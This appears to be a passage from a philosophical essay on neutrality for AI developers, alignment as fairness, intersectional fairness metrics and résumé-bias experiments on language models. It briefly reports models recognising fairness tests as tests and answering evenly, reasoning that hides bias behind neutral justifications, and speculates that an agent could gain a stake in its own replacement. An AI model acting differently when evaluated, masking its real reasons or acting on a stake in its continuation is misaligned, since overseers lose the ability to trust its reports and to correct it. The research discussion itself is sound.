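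Sher also argues that governments have as much right as private individuals to promote the good. Patten replies that if a town builds an expensive lacrosse stadium out of general taxes and offers nothing comparable to anyone else, it makes people who don't care about lacrosse pay for other people's enjoyment. They then have less to spend on the lives they want to lead. An individual who spends her own money on lacrosse does not do this to anyone. Patten concludes that fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that does not apply to individuals in the same way.

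The most general objection is that neutrality rests on liberal values. Thomas Nagel argued in 1973 that the original position assumes an individualistic ideal, in which the best life is spent following one's own path without interference. A believer who cares more about salvation than about choice may see no reason to choose principles behind a veil of ignorance that hides her faith from her. Iris Marion Young and Charles Mills later argued that supposedly impartial standpoints can hide the outlook or the power of dominant groups.

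Patten accepts that neutrality rests on liberal values but denies that this makes it incoherent. The United States could stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to remain friends with Sweden, and it would still be neutral even though its motive was not. Similarly, liberals want a neutral state because they value a fair opportunity for everyone to live by their own conception of the good. This value also limits neutrality, since the state need not be neutral toward a creed that would deny others this opportunity. Patten also treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other considerations can outweigh, rather than an absolute requirement. His defence is coherent, but it gives people who reject the liberal value no reason to accept neutrality.

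### From the state to an AI developer

These arguments concern an institution that taxes and punishes people who cannot easily leave. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* describes Gerald Gaus's case for neutrality, which begins with the claims that coercion is wrong without justification and that political power is always coercive. A company that offers a language model does not coerce its users in this sense, because they can ignore an answer or switch to another model. Similarly, a newspaper can endorse a candidate, and a Catholic publisher can print only Catholic books, without coercing anyone.

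Fisher and colleagues state that the principles behind state neutrality also apply to private developers, but they give little argument for this. They also list considerations against it, namely that companies have a right to free speech, that many users prefer models that share their views, and that users may experience attempts at neutrality as censorship.

The best reason to extend the principle is the influence that a widely used model can have. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's political attitudes, in one case even when nobody intended to persuade them. If ten million voters consulted a model and it changed only one vote in a hundred, 100,000 votes would change. A newspaper columnist rarely has that reach, and columnists with opposite views partly offset each other's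 influence.

Market concentration weakens the reply that users can switch to another model. If a few companies supply most models, or if the leading models share a slant, switching achieves little. Users also need to know about a slant to avoid it. A market with many openly partisan models would respect both companies' speech and users' choices, but it could leave opposing groups without any source that they both trust. Stray and colleagues see this as a danger, and they consider it an essential public good to have several widely used models that people on all sides trust. They do not want every model to be neutral, and they accept that there are good arguments for models built for advocacy.

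Some arguments for state neutrality apply to AI models better than others. Larmore's argument is about coercion, so it has little force against an answer that a user is free to ignore, but Nussbaum's worry about denigration still applies to a model that belittles a user's religion. The lacrosse argument applies to a model that a state school buys with taxpayers' money, but not to a private subscription. The argument from fallibility applies best, because a widely used model can repeat the same mistake to millions of people.

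A developer therefore has more reason to be neutral the more people its model reaches and the fewer real alternatives they have. A church that trains a model for its members, and tells them so, wrongs nobody. A company whose assistant comes on most phones in a country has a much stronger reason to avoid taking sides. That reason still doesn't justify a legal duty, because a law requiring neutrality would restrict the company's speech and let the government decide what counts as neutral.

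### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies Rawls's ideas to alignment, the task of making AI act according to human values. He argues that the main challenge is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs consider fair, rather than discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. Imposing one doctrine through a powerful technology could become a form of domination, even if the doctrine were true.

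One way to find such principles is to look for an overlapping consensus, and Gabriel considers human rights the best candidate. But rights against violence, which have wide support, leave many choices open, and rights to goods such as health care, which give more guidance, have less support. Codes of AI ethics have a similar problem. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents that found convergence on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented among the documents.

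Another way to find principles for AI is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and probably open to human control, and might want it to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* adds that the public can judge general principles more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. However, these principles mostly concern safety and who benefits from AI, so they give a model little help with a question about religion.

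Voting could give principles a legitimacy that a thought experiment cannot, because people would actually have endorsed them. But Kenneth Arrow and others proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one satisfies a few mild conditions all at once. Somebody also has to decide who votes and how, and Gabriel acknowledges that this may raise the same problems again.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling develop the idea into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They criticise two common targets, doing what the user intends and being "helpful, honest and harmless", as incomplete when a model's actions affect several parties. Suppose a landlord asks a model to write a letter evicting a tenant. The landlord's intention does not determine what the model owes the tenant, and "harmless" gives no clear answer either, since even a lawful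 eviction may harm her. They also object that neither target adequately addresses the need to justify a model's conduct to everyone it affects.

They propose as the target principles that result from a fair process and can vary with the context. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly recommends principles that come from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. On this account, a model that does exactly what its user and developer want can still be misaligned if its principles could not have come from such a process.

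It is hard to say what makes a process fair. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A tenant who may lose her home could have a stronger claim than a landlord who wants a more forceful letter, and a vote that counts everybody equally might ignore this difference. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that three existing methods (crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and written constitutions for models) do not give a model's answers political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree about morality.

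A fair process can also produce a principle that is not neutral. The citizens of a devout country might deliberate fairly and decide that their models should encourage prayer. In his 2020 paper, Gabriel allows that societies may adopt different principles, but he wants limits on oppressive or harmful practices even where they are popular. Encouraging prayer need not be oppressive, so a developer in that country might have to choose between the result of a fair process and neutrality of aim.

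### The three senses applied to abortion

Suppose a user asks a model whether abortion should be legal. The model's answer is neutral in aim if the developer did not design it to win people over to either side. If a developer has its model present both sides only because it expects one side's arguments to persuade most readers, the model's answers are not neutral in aim, even if they match a neutral developer's answers word for word. So nobody can tell whether an answer is neutral in aim just by reading it.

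Whether a model's answers have neutrality of justification depends on the developer's reasons for them. On abortion, a company has a neutral reason if its model presents both sides because users disagree in good faith, but not if the model leaves out religious arguments because the company considers religious lives misguided. Public reason does not support leaving them out, since it is a rule for people who make or defend laws, and a model that explains the dispute is doing neither. Omitting religious arguments would also misdescribe why many people oppose abortion.

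Neutrality of effect requires evidence about readers. Suppose 1,000 undecided people read a carefully balanced answer, after which 300 support legal abortion, 200 oppose it and the rest remain undecided. The answer has helped one side, and to equalise its effect the developer would have to strengthen one case or weaken the other, even if the original answer had described both fairly. The developer would also need a baseline, such as what these people would have believed if they had asked a friend or read a newspaper instead. Rawls's reasons for giving up on neutrality of effect therefore apply to models too. But developers can test how their models' answers affect readers, and a large one-sided effect would be a good reason to look for a slant they had missed.

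A model could also answer that abortion is a matter for each woman's conscience. That answer is not neutral, although it resembles the liberal position on religion. Many opponents of abortion believe that a fetus is a person with a right to life, and no liberal leaves the killing of persons to individual conscience. Opponents and supporters of legal abortion therefore disagree partly about who is owed justice, and neutrality between conceptions of the good life cannot settle that. A state has to decide which abortions to allow, but a model can explain what each side believes, and why, without deciding that.

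## The intersectional account of fairness and its case against impartiality

Intersectional fairness considers combinations of attributes, such as being both Black and a woman, and how the disadvantages attached to them interact. The idea comes from US discrimination law, where courts often examined race and sex separately. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that an employer could pass both tests and still discriminate against Black women. Computer scientists have since turned her point into mathematical criteria. Other writers conclude more broadly that standards that seem impartial often fit a dominant group.

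### Discrimination against a combination

Crenshaw's main example is a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. During a recession, it dismissed the workers with the least seniority, including every Black woman it had hired after 1970. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Division* (1976), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against the women.

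The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women, all of them white, before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another suit about race discrimination at the company. It refused to let them combine the two claims because it thought this would create a "super-remedy" that the law's drafters had not intended. It also warned that protecting combinations of traits could open "Pandora's box" by creating a new protected class for each one.

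Crenshaw concludes that under this reasoning the law protects Black women only where their experience matches that of white women or Black men. She notes that some other courts allowed combined claims.

In a later case, Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, the plaintiff had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so the court doubted that she could represent white women and did not let her sue on behalf of all women. That left her with statistics on Black women alone. Two promotions to supervisor would have brought this small group up to its expected share, so the court found no proof of discrimination. Statistical fairness criteria have the same difficulty when applied to combinations of traits, because the groups can be very small.

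### Criteria for combinations

Suppose a program sorts 400 job applicants, 100 from each combination of race and sex.

| | Black | White | Selection rate by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 selected | 20 selected | 40% |
| Women | 20 selected | 60 selected | 40% |
| Selection rate by race | 40% | 40% | |

The program selects the same share of applicants from each race and each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity on both attributes. Yet Black women and white men are only a third as likely to be selected as the other applicants.

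Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. Their criterion, subgroup fairness, applies to every group G in a large collection, which can include all combinations of the protected attributes:

P(G) × |P(Ŷ = 1 | G) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ γ

The first term is the group's share of the population, the second is the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, and γ is the largest product of the two that the auditor will tolerate. Each combination in the example is a quarter of the applicants and has a gap of 20 percentage points, so the product is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The program passes if γ is 0.05 and fails if γ is 0.01. A second version of the criterion compares false positive rates.

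When there are many attributes, an auditor cannot inspect every group and has to search for one that the program treats differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is essentially as hard as a known machine learning problem, which is to find a rule that predicts decisions slightly better than chance. The two problems are linked because if someone can predict the program's decisions from race, sex and age, then the program treats some group differently. No known method solves this problem quickly in the worst case, even for simple kinds of rule.

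Multicalibration applies the same idea to scores. It requires that for every group G in the collection and every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) ≈ s

Suppose that 60 per cent of the Black men and white women in the example are qualified, and 20 per cent of the Black women and white men. A program that gives everybody a score of 0.4 is then calibrated by race and by sex, because 40 per cent of each race and each sex are qualified. It is not calibrated for the four combinations, because it underrates Black men and white women and overrates Black women and white men. A multicalibrated program could give the first two groups a score of 0.6 and the other two 0.2, and an employer who selected people in proportion to those scores would produce the same unequal results as in the table above. Multicalibration therefore protects people from inaccurate scores but not from unequal outcomes.

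Differential fairness does limit unequal outcomes. Foulds and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, based it on the 80 per cent rule in US employment practice, which treats a selection process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of another's. Their criterion covers every outcome y, such as selection or rejection, and every pair of combinations i and j:

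e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | i) / P(Ŷ = y | j) ≤ e^ε

Perfect equality gives an ε of 0, and larger values mean more inequality. In the example, the largest ratio of selection rates is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the largest ratio of rejection rates is 0.8/0.4 = 2. The smallest ε that covers both is ln 3, or about 1.1. A program exactly at the limit of the 80 per cent rule would have an ε of about 0.22 for selection.

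According to *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018), Foulds and colleagues proved that protection for combinations of attributes also covers each attribute alone. If ε is small across all combinations of race and sex, such as Black women and white men, it is also small for race and for sex. The reverse is false, since the program in the example has an ε of 0 for race and for sex but a higher ε for their combinations. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) also describes comparing a program's ε with that of its training data to see whether the program adds to existing inequality.

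### When groups become too small

Ten yes-or-no traits make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If 10,240 job applicants are spread evenly across them, each combination has ten applicants. Suppose a hiring program is fair and gives everybody a 40 per cent chance. By luck alone, it will probably select nobody in about six of the combinations, and at least eight of the ten applicants in about thirteen others. An auditor who applied differential fairness to these raw numbers would get an infinite ε, even though the program is fair.

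Real lists of attributes can be longer. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups in a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Some of these groups might have only one member in the data, so the program's accuracy for such a group would be either zero or 100 per cent.

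Kearns and colleagues' criterion reduces the effect of chance by multiplying each gap by the group's size. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people who most need protection. A group a tenth as large as another can suffer a gap ten times as large before the program fails the criterion. If the limit, γ, is 0.01, a group smaller than one per cent of the population has no protection.

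The weighting can also discourage a developer from collecting data. A program might be correct for 85 per cent of people overall but for only 15 per cent of a minority. If that minority makes up 1 per cent of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and if it makes up 20 per cent, the weighted gap is 0.14. With a γ of 0.05, the program passes in the first case and fails in the second, so gathering more data on the minority can make it fail even though it treats nobody worse than before.

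Himmelreich and colleagues would instead require that a program work well enough for every group, with an allowance for uncertainty. For a group of n people and a measured accuracy of m, they calculate the range

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

and compare it with a minimum standard c. An "optimist" assumes that the program is fair and fails it only if the whole range lies below c. A "pessimist" assumes that it is unfair and passes it only if the whole range lies above c. Suppose that c is 70 per cent and that the program is right about 17 of the 25 people in a group, or 68 per cent. The range runs from about 53 to 83 per cent, so the optimist passes the program and the pessimist does not. With 1,000 people, an accuracy of 67 per cent would fail both tests.

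When data about a small group is missing, the optimist's rule makes the group put up with a program that may be bad, while the pessimist's rule makes the developer collect more evidence. The pessimist's rule seems more suitable for decisions about jobs or medical care. But a minimum standard also permits large inequalities above it. A program that is right about 99 per cent of white men and 75 per cent of Black women could pass, although most people would call that unfair.

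The philosopher Youjin Kong criticised the whole statistical approach in 2022. She argues that researchers focus on combinations of attributes, whereas Crenshaw studied how racism and sexism work together. Her second objection is that there is no natural place to stop dividing people into smaller groups, so wherever researchers stop, their choice of groups is arbitrary and can hide unfairness within them. Her last objection is that equal statistics are too weak a goal, because a program can distribute outcomes equally and do nothing about the oppression that made people unequal. Kong identifies real gaps in the criteria with her first two objections. The third depends on whether an employer's software should correct injustice or merely avoid adding to it.

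### Experiments with résumés

Researchers testing a language model can avoid the shortage of data by writing as many applications as they need. The usual method, taken from studies of human employers, is to submit applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests a race and a sex. Any systematic difference in the responses is evidence of discrimination.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew education, experience and skills at random from realistic distributions, assigned names at random, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score each résumé from 0 to 100. The table shows the average score differences from white men, adjusted for résumé content. The averages in the last row and column give each combination equal weight.

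| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.379 | −0.303 | +0.038 |
| White | +0.223 | 0 | +0.112 |
| Average | +0.301 | −0.152 | |

When tested for race alone, Black applicants score on average only 0.07 points less than white applicants, because a gain for Black women and a loss for Black men largely cancel out. This is the pattern Crenshaw described, although here a test for one attribute overlooks Black men. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 per cent of applicants would succeed. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired than similar white men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

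VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) extends the results to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. These models are now old. An and colleagues tested only entry-level jobs and résumés in a standard format.

Other experiments have found biases in opposite directions. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which convert texts to numbers so that software can find the résumés closest to a job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that these models favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of comparisons. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models favoured female names in only 11 per cent of cases. Black men again did worst. In *Auditing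 large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and applicants who were not white. They suspect that post-training meant to remove bias caused this, but they did not establish it.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released from 2023 to 2026. They matched invented applicants to about 6,000 real job postings and had each model decide whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants, and men 1.9 points more often than women. No later model significantly favoured white applicants or men. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black applicants, with the largest gap, 3 points, in a small Llama model. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant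 gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, which they think changes in post-training could explain. But GPT-3.5 is the only older model in their comparison, and it favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for scores and men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no. The form of the question is only one possible cause of this difference, because the résumés also differed and the two teams may have used different versions of the model. Still, a finding that GPT-3.5 favours men needs a description of the test.

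The details of a realistic task can also create a gap in how models treat different groups. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that in simple tests, an instruction to avoid discrimination kept models close to equal treatment. Adding a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, always in favour of Black applicants and women. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so someone reading it would not have noticed the bias.

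Their remedy changes the model's internal calculations. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed texts about different groups, such as Black and white people, and calculated the average difference in activity between the groups. When the model processed a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint along that difference. This usually reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5, with little loss of general ability in most of the models. It also worked when the only sign of an applicant's race was attendance at a historically Black college.

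Current models seem to do better when names are the only difference. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, accepted or ranked job applicants, loan applicants or people waiting for emergency care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. To check that they could detect bias, they added artificial differences to the triage rankings, and they reliably detected all but the smallest. Moving a candidate to the top of the list had a benefit about as large as any demographic effect they measured, or larger.

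This is good evidence against large biases in those settings, but it does not show that the models are fair. The researchers used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision and switched off the models' reasoning where they could. Their main comparison between Black and white names also pooled men and women, so opposite effects for Black men and Black women could cancel out. The models also nearly always identified an obvious test as a test. When asked to explain in their own words what a set of identical applications was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time, and they always ranked such applications equal.

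The direction of the measured bias also depends on which outcome is studied. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. In all ten combinations of five models and two recruiter roles, the models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1 to 2.8 per cent. This gap appeared within every racial group, while differences by race varied from model to model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found in a single experiment that models rated women as more qualified than identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less, in some models about 89 cents for each dollar paid to men.

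A model can also treat all named groups alike and still score a résumé differently because it has a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names and found two effects that a comparison between men and women would have missed. One model scored an underqualified résumé lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, and another scored a strong résumé higher with either.

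People who review a model's advice may not correct its bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés using a simulated AI whose recommendations favoured some races. Even when the AI was only moderately biased, they followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

Together the experiments show that no single direction of bias is typical of language models. They also support the intersectional point about method, since An and colleagues would have missed most of the effect of race if they had looked only at averages. An employer who wants to know whether a model is fair should therefore test the exact model and prompt it uses, on the decision it uses them for, and compare results across combinations of race and sex.

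### The structural critique

Most of these experiments keep the applicant's record fixed and test whether changing the name changes the result. A model that ignored names would pass, but structural critics object that the record, and the standard for judging it, may already favour one group.

Part of Keita and colleagues' experiment illustrates this. The male and female versions of the résumés differed not only in names and pronouns but also in descriptions, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. When the researchers tested the two influences separately on a sample of 300 résumés, the descriptions typical of men raised the salary estimate regardless of the name, in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. A model that valued those words equally for everyone would pass any test that swaps only names. But Keita and colleagues cite evidence that letters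 of recommendation describe men as decisive and women as caring, so the same rule would lead to lower pay for women. An employer may have good reasons to pay a technical lead more than a people manager. The critic asks whether those reasons concern the work or just reflect how people usually describe men.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young developed the general argument in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). Young argues that nobody can completely set aside every particular point of view, as impartial judgment requires. People keep the assumptions that nobody around them questions, and these tend to be the assumptions of the group that runs the institution. People then mistake that group's outlook for a universal one, and everyone else seems to be asking for special treatment.

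The Moore case fits Crenshaw's description well. The court treated a complaint of discrimination "against females" as general and one of discrimination against Black females as particular. Crenshaw replies that a white woman is not necessarily better placed to represent all women, and that her complaint sounds more general only because she does not have to mention her race.

Charles Mills made a historical version of the argument. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), he argued that the social contract, which philosophers imagined as an agreement among free and equal people to form a government, was in practice an agreement among white people to rule over others. In a 2005 essay, he argued that theories of a perfectly just society offer little guidance on repairing an unjust one, so they can leave existing advantages untouched. For example, the fact that an ideal society would not need affirmative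 action doesn't show that an actual society doesn't need it.

Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein apply similar ideas to statistics in *Data Feminism* (2020). Institutions collect data on what matters to them, so a dataset reflects the priorities of people with the power to collect it. D'Ignazio and Klein recommend that analysts find out who gathered the data, why, and whom they left out. This advice is directly relevant to models that learn from old hiring decisions or from whatever text people happened to publish.

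Ignoring identity can also lead to a wrong answer in conversation. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that when a model interprets a social situation, paying too little attention to identity is itself a substantive position. Suppose a user asks why a Black colleague was upset when someone at work called her hair unprofessional. A model that left race out would miss the most likely explanation. Karvonen and Marks's remedy of neutralising information about race suits a program that screens résumés but would be a poor choice for this conversation.

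The structural critique can lead to a modest conclusion or a radical one. The modest conclusion is that some seemingly neutral standards favour one group, and that people should find and correct them. The evidence on résumés supports this. The radical conclusion is that impartiality is a mistaken ideal, because every judgement comes from some social position. This needs a further argument, because many past failures to be impartial do not show that nobody can do better.

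### Liberal replies

The DeGraffenreid court did not believe that Congress had meant to give Black women "greater standing" than, for example, a Black man. Crenshaw answers this in a footnote about white men who complain of reverse discrimination. Such a man often cannot prove race discrimination, because his employer treats white women well, or sex discrimination, because it treats Black men well. His claim combines race and sex just as the Black women's did, but Crenshaw found no court that had rejected such a claim for combining the two. If everyone can bring a combined claim, allowing Black women to bring one does not give them greater standing.

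This answer is persuasive on liberal grounds, but it exposes a disagreement between liberals and structural critics. In the table of 400 applicants, white men have the same 20 per cent selection rate as Black women. A liberal committed to equal standing would take the two groups' complaints equally seriously. A structural critic would say that the low rate for Black women is worse because it adds to a history of exclusion. Subgroup fairness and differential fairness give the same result for both groups, since neither formula includes any history. These criteria therefore compare intersectional groups but treat them symmetrically, as a liberal would.

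Liberals also reply that employers should judge individuals on merit. If an analyst keeps adding attributes, each group will eventually contain one person, so intersectionality itself seems to lead to individual judgement. Critics can accept this as a goal and still need evidence about groups, because a rejected applicant rarely knows whether the employer discriminated against her, and only a comparison with similar people can show it. The definition of merit remains in dispute. An employer can defend a standard by showing that it predicts good work, but that defence fails if the measure of good work has the same bias, for instance if it comes from managers who undervalue women.

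A harder problem is who chooses the groups. The court's remark about Pandora's box was dismissive, but no employer could check 2,592 groups one by one. Whoever shortens the list decides whose disadvantages count, and well-organised groups are more likely to get onto it than, say, poor people from declining towns. Tests of identical treatment need a list too, since a researcher who swaps Black and white names has already decided to check for race and not for social class or accent. A reasonable way to choose groups is to use evidence of discrimination. Keita and colleagues, for example, included Arab applicants because field experiments had found that employers discriminate against them.

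Liberals can also point out that the structural critique depends on the ideal it attacks. Complaining that a standard favours one group implies that a fair standard would not. On this view, Young and Mills have exposed false claims to impartiality, and the remedy is to be more impartial. Young would replace the judge who tries to think for everyone with a discussion in which the affected groups speak for themselves. Yet that discussion needs rules on who may speak and how participants reach a decision, and those rules should not favour one group either. The critique therefore gives good reasons to change who takes part in setting a standard, but weaker reasons to abandon impartiality as the goal.

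### Neuman's "view from everywhere"

Neuman hopes that language models can combine the two approaches. People in Rawls's original position reach fair principles because they don't know who they are, but critics doubt that anyone can forget so much about themselves. Neuman suggests that a model might instead approach impartiality by drawing on many perspectives. It has no single class, race, sex or biography, but its training text describes the lives and moral traditions of a very wide range of people. He calls the result a "view from everywhere", in contrast to a view from nowhere.

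A model's fair-sounding advice would not prove that it has such a view. As Neuman acknowledges, the advice could come from a blend of the positions in the model's training text. It could also reflect the outlook of educated, English-speaking professionals, or come from post-training that rewarded talk of fairness and inclusion. A model that recommends helping the poor might be applying Rawls's principles, maximising total welfare, or repeating a common political opinion, and could use the same words in each case.

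Neuman therefore proposes experiments that measure a model's choices instead of its wording. The model would face the same dilemma under several conditions. In one it has no assigned identity, in another it is, for example, a rich employer or a poor worker, and in a third it isn't told which position it will occupy. A fourth would give the odds of occupying each position, because a chooser who knows the odds may gamble. An impartial model's answer should not change with its assigned identity.

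He would also invent societies, with groups called Orins, Belans and Taves, so that a model could not rely on familiar political arguments. Each group would have a stated size, income and level of health, and a model that follows Rawls should refuse to make a small, poor group much worse off to raise the average slightly. The experimenter could then replace the invented names with real ones, such as "white" and "Black". If the model's choice changed, it would be responding to the names. A last variation would make a historically dominant group the poorest, to test whether the model helps whoever is worst off or whichever group people usually regard as disadvantaged.

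These are still proposals. Neuman's abstract describes data comparing people, base models and post-trained models, but the paper reports no experiments or results. Its central claim is a hypothesis about what models might do. An earlier study, *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), did give models five moral dilemmas, such as which of nine people to leave behind when a lifeboat holds eight. Several models at first declined to choose. But the study does not estimate statistical differences between models, and its dilemmas do not test whether changing someone's identity changes the answer.

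The résumé experiments come closer to such a test, and they count against any claim that models are impartial by nature. These models all learned from huge and varied collections of text, yet many of them treated résumés differently depending on the name. Where newer models do not, post-training explains this at least as well as a view from everywhere does. Tests with invented groups would help to separate the two explanations, although a model might still recognise that it was being tested for fairness, as the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment usually did.

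Neuman accepts much of the structural critique of his own idea. Marginalised people may appear in the training text mainly through outsiders' descriptions. A developer could add more testimony from marginalised people themselves, but would then have to decide whether to weight voices by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and Neuman says there is no neutral way to decide. He also thinks a model's apparent impartiality may depend on its having nothing to gain. A model working as a company's agent, with long-term goals and control over resources, could gain a stake in decisions about those resources or about its own replacement.

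Neuman would therefore limit models to an advisory role. They could point out whom a policy hurts, or which principle a proposal assumes, and the people affected could correct them. A model can also play the part of a poor woman, but he warns that it might only copy her vocabulary, or match the average opinion of poor women in surveys, without reproducing how they weigh competing concerns. Researchers could check this by giving the same dilemmas to real people and to models playing people with matching identities. Even a model that passed could not replace those people, because a government with a duty to consult a community does not fulfil it by asking a model what the community would say.

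## Whether political neutrality is possible, and ways to approximate it

Structural critics doubt that anyone can judge without a standpoint. Fisher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about language models and politics. They argue that no model can be politically neutral, by which they mean favouring no political viewpoint over another, but that developers can approximate neutrality in eight ways. Their case for impossibility has roughly these premises:

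- Every answer on a political topic takes some position, and neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility.
- The centre offers no way out, because moderate views are political positions too.
- Doing nothing favours the stronger side.
- Nobody can check whether an act was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its true intention is hard to know.
- Models learn from biased text and biased human raters. They also choose words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still slant a particular answer.

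### Testing the premises

The claim that every answer takes a position confuses taking a side in a dispute with taking a position on how to handle it. If a user asks whether the United States should have stricter gun laws, a model that sets out both sides' arguments takes the position that both deserve a hearing, but it takes no position on gun laws. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, follows the legal scholar Michael Perry in arguing that no justification for neutral politics can itself be neutral, since theocrats and Stalinists, for example, want a different kind of politics. This argument shows that nobody can, even in principle, be neutral about everything, including the worth of neutrality. But a model can still be neutral between the two sides of one dispute, just as Patten thinks a state can be neutral for reasons that are not themselves neutral. Fisher and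 colleagues similarly concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance.

Iwasa illustrates the point about the centre with numbers. Suppose a state has to choose one level of some good. Citizen A wants −4 and citizen B wants 6, so a level of 1 is equally far from both. If citizen C then arrives and wants 1, that level favours C, and no other level is equally far from all three. This counts against a model that answers the gun question by recommending moderate restrictions. But unlike the state, a model does not have to pick a level, because it can describe what A, B and C each want.

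Whether inaction counts as favouring the stronger side depends on how neutrality is defined. The philosopher Alan Montefiore imagined two children who each ask their father to back them in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. If neutrality means having neutral effects, the father favours the stronger child either way. Joseph Raz, who defined neutrality as helping or hindering the parties equally, concluded instead that the father can be neutral and still be unfair to the weaker child. Similarly, a model that won't write campaign leaflets for anyone treats a gun lobby with paid writers and a group of volunteers alike, although the volunteers lose more.

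Raz also argued that people can judge the same act by conflicting baselines. Uruguay had no ties with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose it could have sold both countries something useful that only one was short of. Withholding the goods hinders the country that needs them if the baseline is what Uruguay could have done, but supplying them helps that country if the baseline is what Uruguay did before the war. Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, replied that the parties' rational expectations determine which baseline applies, and Iwasa answers that expectations vary with people's assumptions. Expectations may be a better guide for language models, since a developer can announce in advance what its model will do for everyone. A developer that tried to help the weaker side instead would have to identify it, and Stray and colleagues point out that opponents often disagree about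 who has more power.

Intentions and effects are hard to check, but this does not show that neutrality is impossible. A referee can be neutral even if nobody can prove it. Training instructions are evidence of a developer's intentions, and experiments can estimate how an answer changes readers' opinions. Patten's neutrality of treatment is easier to check, because it concerns the policy rather than its motives or results. For example, anyone can see if a model writes a speech for gun rights but refuses to write one for gun control.

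Trying to remove a model's effects on opinion would also make the model worse. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) warns that a model trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would lie to stop them from changing their minds. Stray and colleagues add that such a model would have to hide the facts most likely to persuade the user.

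Biased text and raters make a slanted model likely but not inevitable, because a developer can measure a slant and train against it. Fisher and colleagues describe removing bias as an unsolved research problem, whereas the policy brief from Stanford HAI calls neutrality "theoretically and practically impossible". Randomness is a smaller obstacle, because a model can be neutral overall despite an occasional slanted answer, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads five times in a row. However, overall neutrality doesn't help a user who sees only the slanted answer.

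### Neutrality by degrees

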